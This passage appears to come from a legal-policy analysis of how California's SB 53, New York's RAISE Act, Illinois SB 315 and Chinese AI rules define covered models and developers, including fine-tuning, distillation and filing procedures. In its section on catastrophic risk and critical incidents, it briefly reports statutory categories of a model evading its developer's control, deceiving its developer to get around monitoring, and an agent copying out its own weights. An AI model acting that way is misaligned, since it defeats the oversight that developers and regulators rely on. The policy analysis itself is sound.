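The last row of the table is odd because all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would face no penalty under that clause. The attorney general might try a remedy under another law, since SB 53 leaves those intact. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. The penalties are modest even for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning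 $500 million, and most of the companies concerned earn far more.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The law is concerned with very large harms. Under the statute in AGORA, a *catastrophic risk* must be foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

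- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

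If the pharmacy chatbot gave 60 customers the same wrong dose over a year, and all of them ended up in the hospital, this would probably not qualify. There would be 60 incidents rather than one, and bad advice about painkillers is not on the list of things the model has to do. A smaller harm can still be a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
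- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

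The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, partly because of late amendments to the bill. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not qualify. An agent copying its own weights to a rented server would not qualify either, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. The European Commission does count a model copying out its own weights as a serious incident. California's definition gives companies fewer trivial events to report, but a state would want to know about stolen weights before anybody gets hurt.

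### When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, but does not define the phrase. Large developers set their own test for when a model has changed enough to require a new report, and must explain that test in their framework.

Suppose a framework treats an update as substantial only if it raises the model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge by at least ten points. The developer would not have to report an update that adds nine points, or one that leaves the score unchanged but makes the model much more willing to answer dangerous questions. Three updates of nine points each would also go unreported, unless the framework measured change from the last version the developer had reported on. The developer would be in breach if it ignored its own test, but probably not if it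 had chosen a poor one.

The risk in letting larger frontier developers set their own test for when a model is "substantially modified" is limited, because outsiders can read the test and complain about it, and a developer is better placed than a legislator to know which changes matter. The arrangement works less well for smaller frontier developers. They must also report on substantially modified models, but they need not have a framework, so neither they nor anyone else has a definition of "substantially" to go by.

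### Does a fine-tuner become a frontier developer?

SB 53 is harder to apply when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^20 operations of its own, a millionth of the statutory threshold. The statute's text supports two readings of this case.

On the broad reading, the startup is a frontier developer. The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," and this wording does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own. The fine-tuned model therefore has a total slightly above 2×10^26 and is a frontier model. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the startup has trained a frontier model. Gluck also reads the count as cumulative, covering initial training and any later modification,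 but does not discuss the case where two companies did the work.

The narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which requires a person to have trained a frontier model and also to be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The startup has used only 10^20 operations. If the original developer's compute counted as the startup's, the words "has used" would add nothing, and courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a frontier developer as somebody with access to the compute the threshold requires, which supports this reading. The legislature also wrote in the statute's findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

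The argument from wording is weaker than it looks, and a court could go either way on the text alone. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with enough compute, so an unfinished training run has not produced one yet. On either reading, the words about intention cover a developer who is still training. The definition also refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and the rule about including the original run could be one of them.

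The consequences favor the narrow reading. Suppose a pharmacy chain with $600 million in revenue has its own staff fine-tune an open-weight frontier model on old customer questions to make a chatbot about painkillers. On the broad reading, the chain becomes a *large* frontier developer, because revenue from any source counts, not just revenue from AI. It would have to publish a framework on biological weapons and loss of control, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of the model. Almost any big company that customized such a model would be in the same position. Legislators who cut the bill back so heavily are unlikely to have wanted that.

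But the narrow reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases the weights, and another trains it further with 2×10^25. The final model's total is 1.1×10^26, so it is a frontier model. On the narrow reading, neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for the model. The EU guidelines have a similar gap just above 10^25.

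A corporate group could arrange this on purpose by having one subsidiary do the pre-training and another do the reinforcement learning. The statute adds up affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their compute. A judge would probably treat this as evasion, but would find the case harder if two unrelated companies had built on each other's work. Adding one sentence to the statute would settle both cases, for example by making a modifier a frontier developer only if its own compute exceeded a stated amount.

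### Modified and distilled models in SB 1047, New York and Illinois

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, had a rule of this kind. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least $10 million of their own compute. The startup and the pharmacy chain would have known immediately that it didn't cover them.

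A fixed amount would have covered proportionally smaller changes as models became more expensive, since $10 million is a tenth of the cost of a $100 million model but only a hundredth of the cost of a $1 billion model. The EU avoided this problem by using a share of the original compute, but modifiers often don't know that figure. The dollar amount seems the better choice for a law that companies must be able to use without access to the developer's records, because they know what they spent.

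New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went furthest on distillation, at least at first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered two kinds of frontier model: those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and those made by distilling a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that a developer releasing a smaller version of a frontier model should keep the same responsibilities.

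Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, suggest that this was because SB 53's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

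Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3×10^26 operations, then spends $8 million and 2×10^25 operations training a student to imitate it. The student would have been a frontier model under New York's original bill, but it almost certainly is not one under the amended act or SB 53. The count of operations includes those used to modify a preceding model, but training a student from scratch on the teacher's answers does not modify the teacher. The student might qualify if the developer made it by trimming the teacher's own weights and training what was left.

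If a competitor trained the student on answers it had collected through the teacher's public website, the competitor has no duties under SB 53. If the teacher's developer trained the student, that company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But its framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to cover frontier models, so it can release the student without any of them. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models, but doesn't require them to.

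The one exception is SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of *foundation* models, with no compute threshold. An employee at a frontier developer who reasonably believes that the student could help somebody make a nerve agent is therefore legally protected if they report it, even though the company doesn't have to publish anything about the model. The broader definition may be left over from earlier drafts, since late amendments removed foundation models below the threshold from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

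The amended New York act has the same problem with fine-tuning as SB 53, because the New York State Senate text copies SB 53's counting rule and definition of a frontier developer almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This is clearly right for a company that rents access to a model, but a company that changes the weights does more than build an application. New York may be able to settle the matter sooner than California because its act gives regulators rulemaking power. Unlike SB 53, the act also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research.

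Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is that large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits. California had considered requiring audits but dropped them from SB 53. The engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly website, an earlier text than the final act, uses the same counting rule and has no separate rule for distilled models in its definition of a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer a little differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." This fits the narrow reading slightly better, because it most naturally refers to the compute used by the person doing the training. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins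 Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the thresholds in all three states as "materially identical," and lawyers advising a fine-tuner would be unwise to rely on the difference.

### The case for regulating the company

SB 53 is only partly a law about companies, as the example of the student model shows. A company comes under the law because of one model, and most of its duties then concern that model and others of the same size. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who published their paper a few months before the final version of SB 53, would go further and regulate the company itself, using a threshold such as $1 billion a year in AI spending.

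One argument for regulating the company rather than the model is that compute is a poor measure of capability, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed. SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a model like o1-mini, however good it was at coding. A law that applied to the company could cover such a model without anyone having to work out how many operations went into it, or whether it was a new model or a version of an old one.

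The other part is the comparison with banks. Much of what could go wrong at an AI developer is not tied to any particular model. Suppose a company gives an unreleased research agent broad access to its own computers, keeps its training methods on a poorly protected server, and lets its sales department overrule its safety team. A report on a chatbot it had already released would reveal none of this. If the danger comes from how the company works, it makes sense to inspect that all year round instead of whenever the company releases something.

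A spending threshold would also exempt small companies. The startup that fine-tuned a frontier model with 10^20 operations would fall outside the law, however "has used" was interpreted. Such a law would cover the well-funded company with no sales, which SB 53 treats as a minor developer.

Several provisions of SB 53 already fit this approach, especially the summaries of risk from internal use, the rules on protecting model weights and the whistleblower protections. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as combining thresholds for developers and for models, with most requirements applying only when a company meets both. Whether California should adopt the approach fully depends on how serious the following objections are.

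Regulators would still need some technical measure to find the right companies. A company that spends a billion dollars on AI could be training a frontier model or developing self-parking cars. If the law is about catastrophic risk, it should not cover the second kind of company, and the obvious way to exclude it is to ask what kind of model each company trains and with how much compute. Spending also raises accounting questions at least as awkward as those raised by counting operations. Regulators would have to decide whether to include chips that a company bought this year but will use for five, or chips used to train models at night and serve customers during the day. This objection seems right but not very damaging, because a rough compute figure used once to decide whether the law covers a company matters less than a precise one used to decide the status of every model.

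Small companies are a bigger problem. A firm with 20 employees can distill a large model or strip the safeguards from an open one, and no sensible spending threshold would cover it. On the narrow reading, SB 53 misses it too. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He then signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. His position is somewhat less inconsistent because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did, but SB 53 still has the weakness he identified.

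Released weights are even harder to regulate through a law about companies, because good processes inside the developer don't protect anyone from a modified copy. SB 53 partly addresses this at release by defining *deploy* to include making a model available for modification and copying, so a large developer's risk assessments must consider what strangers might do with the weights. After release, the developer's duties are less clear. It must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but the statute doesn't say whether these include a copy that someone in another country has retrained, and the developer may never hear about the incident.

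Regulating the company works best where the most dangerous models are expensive and stay on their developers' servers. Frontier models fit that description fairly well when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, and the very best models still do. The approach works less well where cheap copies soon follow.

### Uses and capabilities as alternatives

In his veto message, Newsom also made a case for regulating uses. He objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. A wrong answer about painkillers from the pharmacy chatbot is equally harmful whether the model is small or large, and SB 53 does not address it in either case. The person who decides to offer the chatbot to sick customers can better prevent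 that harm than the developer, who may not know about the pharmacy.

This reasoning works much less well for the harms SB 53 is about. Someone building a biological weapon would not comply with a rule requiring an impact assessment of their use of AI. Criminal law already punishes that person afterwards, but only the developer can test in advance whether the model would help. The same is true when a model evades its developer's control, since there may be no user who chose the dangerous use. Rules about uses and rules about developers therefore mostly deal with different problems, and a state that wanted to prevent both bad medical advice and bioweapons would need both kinds.

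The most direct approach would be to define a frontier model by what it can do. A law could cover any model that can give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen or break into a well-defended network on its own, regardless of size, cost or revenue. It would cover the distilled student if it had learned the dangerous skill from its teacher, but not a huge model that was only good at poetry.

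Such a definition is difficult to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares possible thresholds by how early one can determine them, how measurable they are, and whether outsiders can verify them. A capability test can't be applied early. The 20-person firm would find out that it was a frontier developer only after training the model, and only if it ran the tests, which it might have reason to avoid. Somebody also has to choose the test and replace it when it becomes too easy for newer models. However, an outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but often has to guess at the training compute. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

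SB 53 in effect uses compute and revenue to choose which companies to regulate, then requires the large ones to define capability thresholds in their frameworks. This approach is reasonable because decisions about safeguards depend on what a model can do, and an error in the compute threshold mostly means that a harmless model needs some paperwork or that a dangerous small one needs none. The weakness is that each company sets its own capability thresholds. A state that trusted its evaluators could set some of them itself and apply them to any model, including small ones, that a regulator had reason to suspect.

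### Keeping the definitions up to date

The 10^26-operation threshold will exclude increasingly capable models unless it is updated, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly favors the law, says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in January 2030 could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 with an eighth as many, 1.25×10^25, and be far below the threshold.

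Over the same period, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold in 2026, but repeats the projection of over 200 by 2030. Most of those will be far behind the frontier. Legislators would therefore have to raise the threshold to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering models that can do a particular kind of damage. SB 53 includes both aims, but its instruction for updating the definition favors the first, since "frontier model" is meant to apply to models at the frontier of AI development. A model as dangerous as today's best could in time fall outside the definition because better ones existed.

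By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill instead let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it. Its recommendations must also align with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may propose criteria based on capabilities as well as on compute and revenue.

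The California Department of Technology appears not to have recommended anything yet. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it invited comments on the three definitions before June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on January 1 and shows no filing.

Only the legislature can change the law, whatever the yearly report recommends. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for lacking "updateability," though it also notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. A yearly report may be enough for that legislature but would be useless in Congress, which rarely returns to a subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies to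 cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

The state government has since proposed measures that go further than SB 53. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the vetoed SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Government Operations Agency published its proposals in November. They include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

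These are recommendations, separate from the Department of Technology's report on definitions. If the legislature applied baseline standards to all AI companies, coverage would depend less on the 10^26 threshold and much more on who counts as an AI company. A contractor that fine-tunes a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, could no longer assume it was too small to be covered.

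## China's rules: registered algorithms and generative AI services

China's main AI rules apply when a company uses an algorithm or a model to provide a service in mainland China, regardless of who trained the model or how much compute the training took. A ten-person startup with a popular chatbot therefore has more obligations under the generative AI rules than a laboratory that trains an enormous model but never lets the public use it.

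China's legislature put a general AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Without a general law, words like "model" and "provider" have no single definition, and one product can come under several sets of rules at once.

### The algorithm registry

The oldest of these rules are the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. The English translation, Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists five types of algorithm that companies use to provide information to users:

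- generative or synthetic algorithms, such as one that writes news summaries
- personalized recommendation, such as a feed of short videos
- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics
- search filtering, such as the results page of a search engine
- dispatching and decision-making, such as the assignment of orders to delivery drivers

All providers of services that use such an algorithm have some duties. They must let users switch off personalized recommendations. A shopping app may not use its customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and a delivery platform must protect its drivers' pay and rest.

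Only providers of services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" have to enter their algorithms in a registry. The provisions do not define this phrase, but 2018 regulations on security assessments apply it to forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and other services that let the public express opinions or could mobilize people to act. The duty depends on the service's possible influence on the public, so a social network might have to file a ranking formula that an online shop for tractor parts could use without filing.

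Under Article 24, the provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service, so it can launch before filing. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number. On paper, completeness is the only condition for acceptance, so the regulator does not have to judge whether the algorithm is safe. The provider must display the number on its website or app and report any change in the filed information within 10 working days.

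*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the registry's early entries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the first 30 in August 2022. The entry for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo describes a formula in words: add a topic's search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiply the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient."

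The entry doesn't explain how Weibo measures any of these quantities, and Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed what it says. But it shows that a company registers an algorithm as used in one of its own named products. A rival social network with an identical formula would have to file its own entry. If Weibo began using the formula to choose advertisements, the entry for hot search would not describe that use.

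CAC receives more information than it publishes. The registry's user manual requires companies to name each training data set and its source, disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over their code. They also doubt that CAC has the expertise to make full use of the information it receives, citing a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

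### Deep synthesis: several filings for one algorithm

The 2023 rules on deep synthesis cover text, speech, music, images, video and virtual characters that companies generate or alter with deep learning and similar techniques. Regulators were worried mainly about deepfakes and cloned voices, but the definition overlaps so much with generative AI that it also covers most chatbots.

The rules divide duties among three roles. A *service provider* offers deep synthesis to users, a *technical supporter* supplies the technology behind the service, and a *user* makes or shares content with it. The duties include checking users' real identities, managing training data and content, and labeling synthetic material. Users may not make illegal content, but they don't have to file anything. Service providers and technical supporters must both file if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize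 people, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun.

Suppose a karaoke company buys voice-cloning technology from a speech company for its app. The speech company files as a technical supporter and describes how it supports its customers. The karaoke company files as a service provider and describes its app and what the app does. It can't rely on the speech company's filing. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that a company that buys the technology must file "regardless of the supplier's record-filing status." If the speech company then launches its own voice app, it must file again as a service provider, and the registry would hold three entries for one algorithm.

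The search company Baidu, for example, has one filing as a service provider for the app and website of its chatbot ERNIE, and another as a technical supporter for the version it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who wrote it, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

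Because the duties are divided by role rather than assigned to a single company, the regulator already has a file on both companies if somebody uses the karaoke app to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. It needn't decide in advance whether the fault lay in the technology or in the app. The division also creates a lot of duplicate paperwork. App stores help enforce the filing duty, since they can refuse or remove an app that lacks the required filing.

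### Generative AI offered to the public

The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including companies that supply the service from abroad. The measures exclude research and development that the public can't access, so they don't cover a laboratory just because it trains a model.

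A company that only sells access to its model through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model, still counts as a provider, according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina. Sabio adds that a system for a company's own employees generally falls outside the measures. It is less clear whether the measures cover products for business customers. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise gave examples suggesting that regulators interpreted "public" broadly and sometimes included services meant only for businesses, but Bit Wise concluded that consumer products faced much higher hurdles.

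Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent illegal and discriminatory content, and handle complaints. The content must also reflect "core socialist values." The measures treat these duties as part of running a service. The Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar view of liability in China's first case about an AI hallucination (a false statement that a model makes up), holding that generative AI is a service rather than a product, according to Legal 500. The distinction matters to an injured customer because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

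Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. For the filing, it refers to the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which have a light procedure with documents due shortly after launch. In practice, CAC has added a second, much more demanding procedure that Article 17 does not set out. A lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

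### Filing and registration

A public chatbot may need both the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and one of two newer procedures for generative AI. Chinese lawyers call this "double filing." A company needs a generative AI *filing* if it offers its own model, a model it has fine-tuned, or an open-weight model it runs itself. It needs a *registration* if its application directly calls a model that someone else has already filed. In either case the company applies to CAC's local office, which handles registrations itself, but filings are completed with the national office.

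The latest official figures are in CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Sabio gives those for June.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
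| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by two thirds. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications and CAC completed 133 filings. One would expect registrations to grow faster than filings as more companies build on models that others have filed.

The figure of 1,245 counts services, not models. If ten companies each download the same open-weight model and run it for the public, they need ten filings. A hundred companies that call one filed model through its API need a hundred registrations but no new filing. The number of distinct sets of weights in use could therefore be much lower, though CAC doesn't publish it.

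Every application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, so a user of a travel app's chatbot, for example, can find out which company's model it runs on. An application that calls a foreign model nobody has filed in China generally can't use the registration route. Its operator would have to attempt a full filing, which requires a lot of technical evidence from the foreign developer, so the developer can keep its model out of public Chinese products by not providing it.

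### What happens before a filing

A full filing covers the model as well as the service around it. The company describes the model's architecture, version, training and computing resources, and has to explain where the training data came from. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

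The technical baseline is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. According to Sabio, it covers the filtering of training data, tests of the model's output, backdoors, incident response and the separation of training computers from those that serve users. It also requires one set of test questions that the model must refuse to answer and another that it must not refuse. The second set is included because a chatbot that refused every question about history would do very well on the first set but couldn't help a student with the subject.

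Officials then test the product using accounts the company gives the provincial office, though some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies do the testing for CAC. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The process can take months, and Sabio finds no guaranteed national time limit. A common cause of delay is a documented safeguard that doesn't work in the product.

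CAC hasn't published what its own testers look for. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content security (control over illegal and politically unacceptable output) to come first. The self-assessment also covers discrimination, privacy, intellectual property, factual errors and attempts to trick the model. A test of harmful output could cover instructions for making a weapon. But Sabio's list includes no test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself or evade its developer's control, both central to California's law and the EU's rules on systemic risk.

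Accounts of the procedure also conflict. Some of Bit Wise's sources said companies start the process, while others said it starts when CAC requests it after the ordinary algorithm filing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward the documents. Both accounts could be true, in different provinces. The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers warned that the procedure kept changing. Sabio's guide, last updated in August 2026, still says no public checklist covers every province.

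### When a changed model needs a new filing

For a company that adapts somebody else's model, the practical question is whether it can register or has to file. Sabio's answer depends mainly on who controls and operates the model:

| What the company does | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model through an API | Registration |
| Adds standing instructions to a filed model | Registration may be available |
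| Connects a filed model to a searchable store of documents | Often registration, depending on the design and the local office |
| Fine-tunes the weights | Filing |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers, unchanged | Filing |
| Merges models, or materially changes the safety layer | Probably filing |
| Uses a model only for its own staff | Generally neither |

The company that offers the modified model to the public must make the filing. The original developer's filing doesn't change, and the developer doesn't become responsible for the new service merely because the service uses its weights.

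The filing requirement does not depend on compute. If a travel company fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few thousand questions about visas and opens it to customers, it needs a full filing, even though the training might take only an afternoon. It would also need one if it ran the downloaded model unmodified. Under the EU's one-third rule, by contrast, a travel company would almost never become the model's provider.

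China's approach therefore covers two kinds of change that compute thresholds miss: low-compute fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, and distillation. The filing is based on how the fine-tuned model behaves, not how much training it had. Developers also have to file a distilled model before offering it to the public, whatever the size of the teacher model.

The table has little official support, however. CAC's notice says only that registration is for applications that "directly call" the capabilities of a filed model, through an API or in some other way. One can reasonably infer that a fine-tuned model is no longer the filed one, and that a copy on the travel company's servers isn't part of the service that the developer filed, but the notice doesn't state either point. AppInChina also sells help with filings, which gives it some reason to advise caution. A company would be wise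 to ask its local office before choosing a design.

Fine-tuning a model through a developer's API, with the weights still on the developer's servers, fits two rows of the table. The customer is calling a filed model, which suggests registration, but fine-tuning has changed that model, which suggests filing. If a filing is necessary, it is also unclear who should make it. Sabio's emphasis on control and operation suggests the developer should, but the company offering the service is generally responsible, and here that is the customer.

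Basing the filing requirement on whether a company changes a model's weights also gives companies an odd incentive. To avoid a filing, the travel company could try to get the behavior it wants from a long set of standing instructions and a large store of documents, even though instructions can change a chatbot's answers at least as much as light fine-tuning does. Local offices have some room to deal with this, since registration isn't automatic and the applicant remains responsible for its own content controls.

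A provider that updates its own filed model must reassess it after a "material" update and report changes to the filed information. Neither Sabio nor CAC's notice specifies how large an update must be to count as material. Of the more than 1,100 services already filed, the notice lists only one whose filed information changed in September and October. Developers must have updated far more than one model in those months. Most updates may not affect the filed information, or the notice may omit many reported changes, but it's hard to believe that CAC retests a model each time it improves.

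The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably couldn't put every generative AI service through the full filing procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when fewer than 200 services had been filed, that CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. CAC doesn't seem to have made that change, though the national informatization plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a better filing procedure.

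### Labels, companions and ethics review

Several later rules attach duties to something other than a service's algorithm or model. Labeling rules in force since September 1, 2025 effectively regulate the individual picture or recording, because duties follow it from one company to the next. Providers must label AI-generated content with a notice people can see or hear, such as one at the start of a video, and with a second label in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and tell users when something is AI-generated, even if they have no AI of their own and no connection with the company whose model made it.

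Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover companion chatbots and other services that simulate a human personality or provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Legal 500, providers must make clear that the companion is an AI, guard against emotional dependence, protect minors, and refrain from manipulation. Whether the measures apply depends on the kind of relationship the service offers. The same model could power a tax helper and a virtual girlfriend, and only the virtual girlfriend would be covered. Such a service also needs a generative AI filing, and CAC's figures for September and October include one service of this type.

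The ethics review measures, in effect on a trial basis since March 2026, apply to an organization's AI activities. Most activities need approval from the organization's own ethics committee. Some also need review by outside experts, including work on systems that can influence human behavior, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI for settings where safety is critical. Because an activity can begin long before there is a service, the measures could apply to research that the generative AI rules exclude. Of China's domestic rules, they come closest to supervising models that developers don't release. But the committee is part of the organization whose work it reviews, so it is a weak check on a company that wants to move quickly.

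The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It is the first provision on AI governance in a national statute of this kind, and it gives regulators a stronger legal basis for future rules. It doesn't create detailed duties for companies or define a new regulated unit.

### Agents and the phones they run on

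Chinese regulators have begun to treat agents as a separate category. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a column from December 4, quotes the definition that three ministries and agencies adopted in May 2026, which describes an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, and as "an important form of AI products and services." By that definition an agent is a system rather than a model. The column also reports that the national informatization plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, of models that run on phones, and of human-like services. The plan isn't itself a rule, so a company that launches an agent today still has to work out which existing procedure applies.

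The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) files a model as a generative AI service even if it runs on the phone itself and doesn't need the provider's servers. The agency announced seven such services in July 2026, including Apple Intelligence, and three more in September, including one called "YOYO Claw," according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026).

On November 6 the industry ministry added requirements for phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices sold with an agent installed. Like ordinary phones, these devices need testing before they can connect to China's telecom networks. The ministry now wants that process to include a risk assessment and closer control of what the agent may access and do, as 周 (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* for the news agency Xinhua. The ministry therefore regulates the device and its agent as one unit. App developers are also to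 declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, so a bank, for example, could keep a phone's agent out of its customers' accounts.

The notice also requires a company that wants to upgrade an agent on devices already in use to draw up a plan, have experts assess it, and seek comments before offering the upgrade to users. 周's summary includes no minimum size for the upgrades covered. Applying these steps to every small fix would delay urgent security updates, so the ministry will presumably have to distinguish between upgrades.

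### A compute threshold for exports

China has a draft rule that uses the same figure as California's SB 53, but to control exports. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The comment period ended on November 15.

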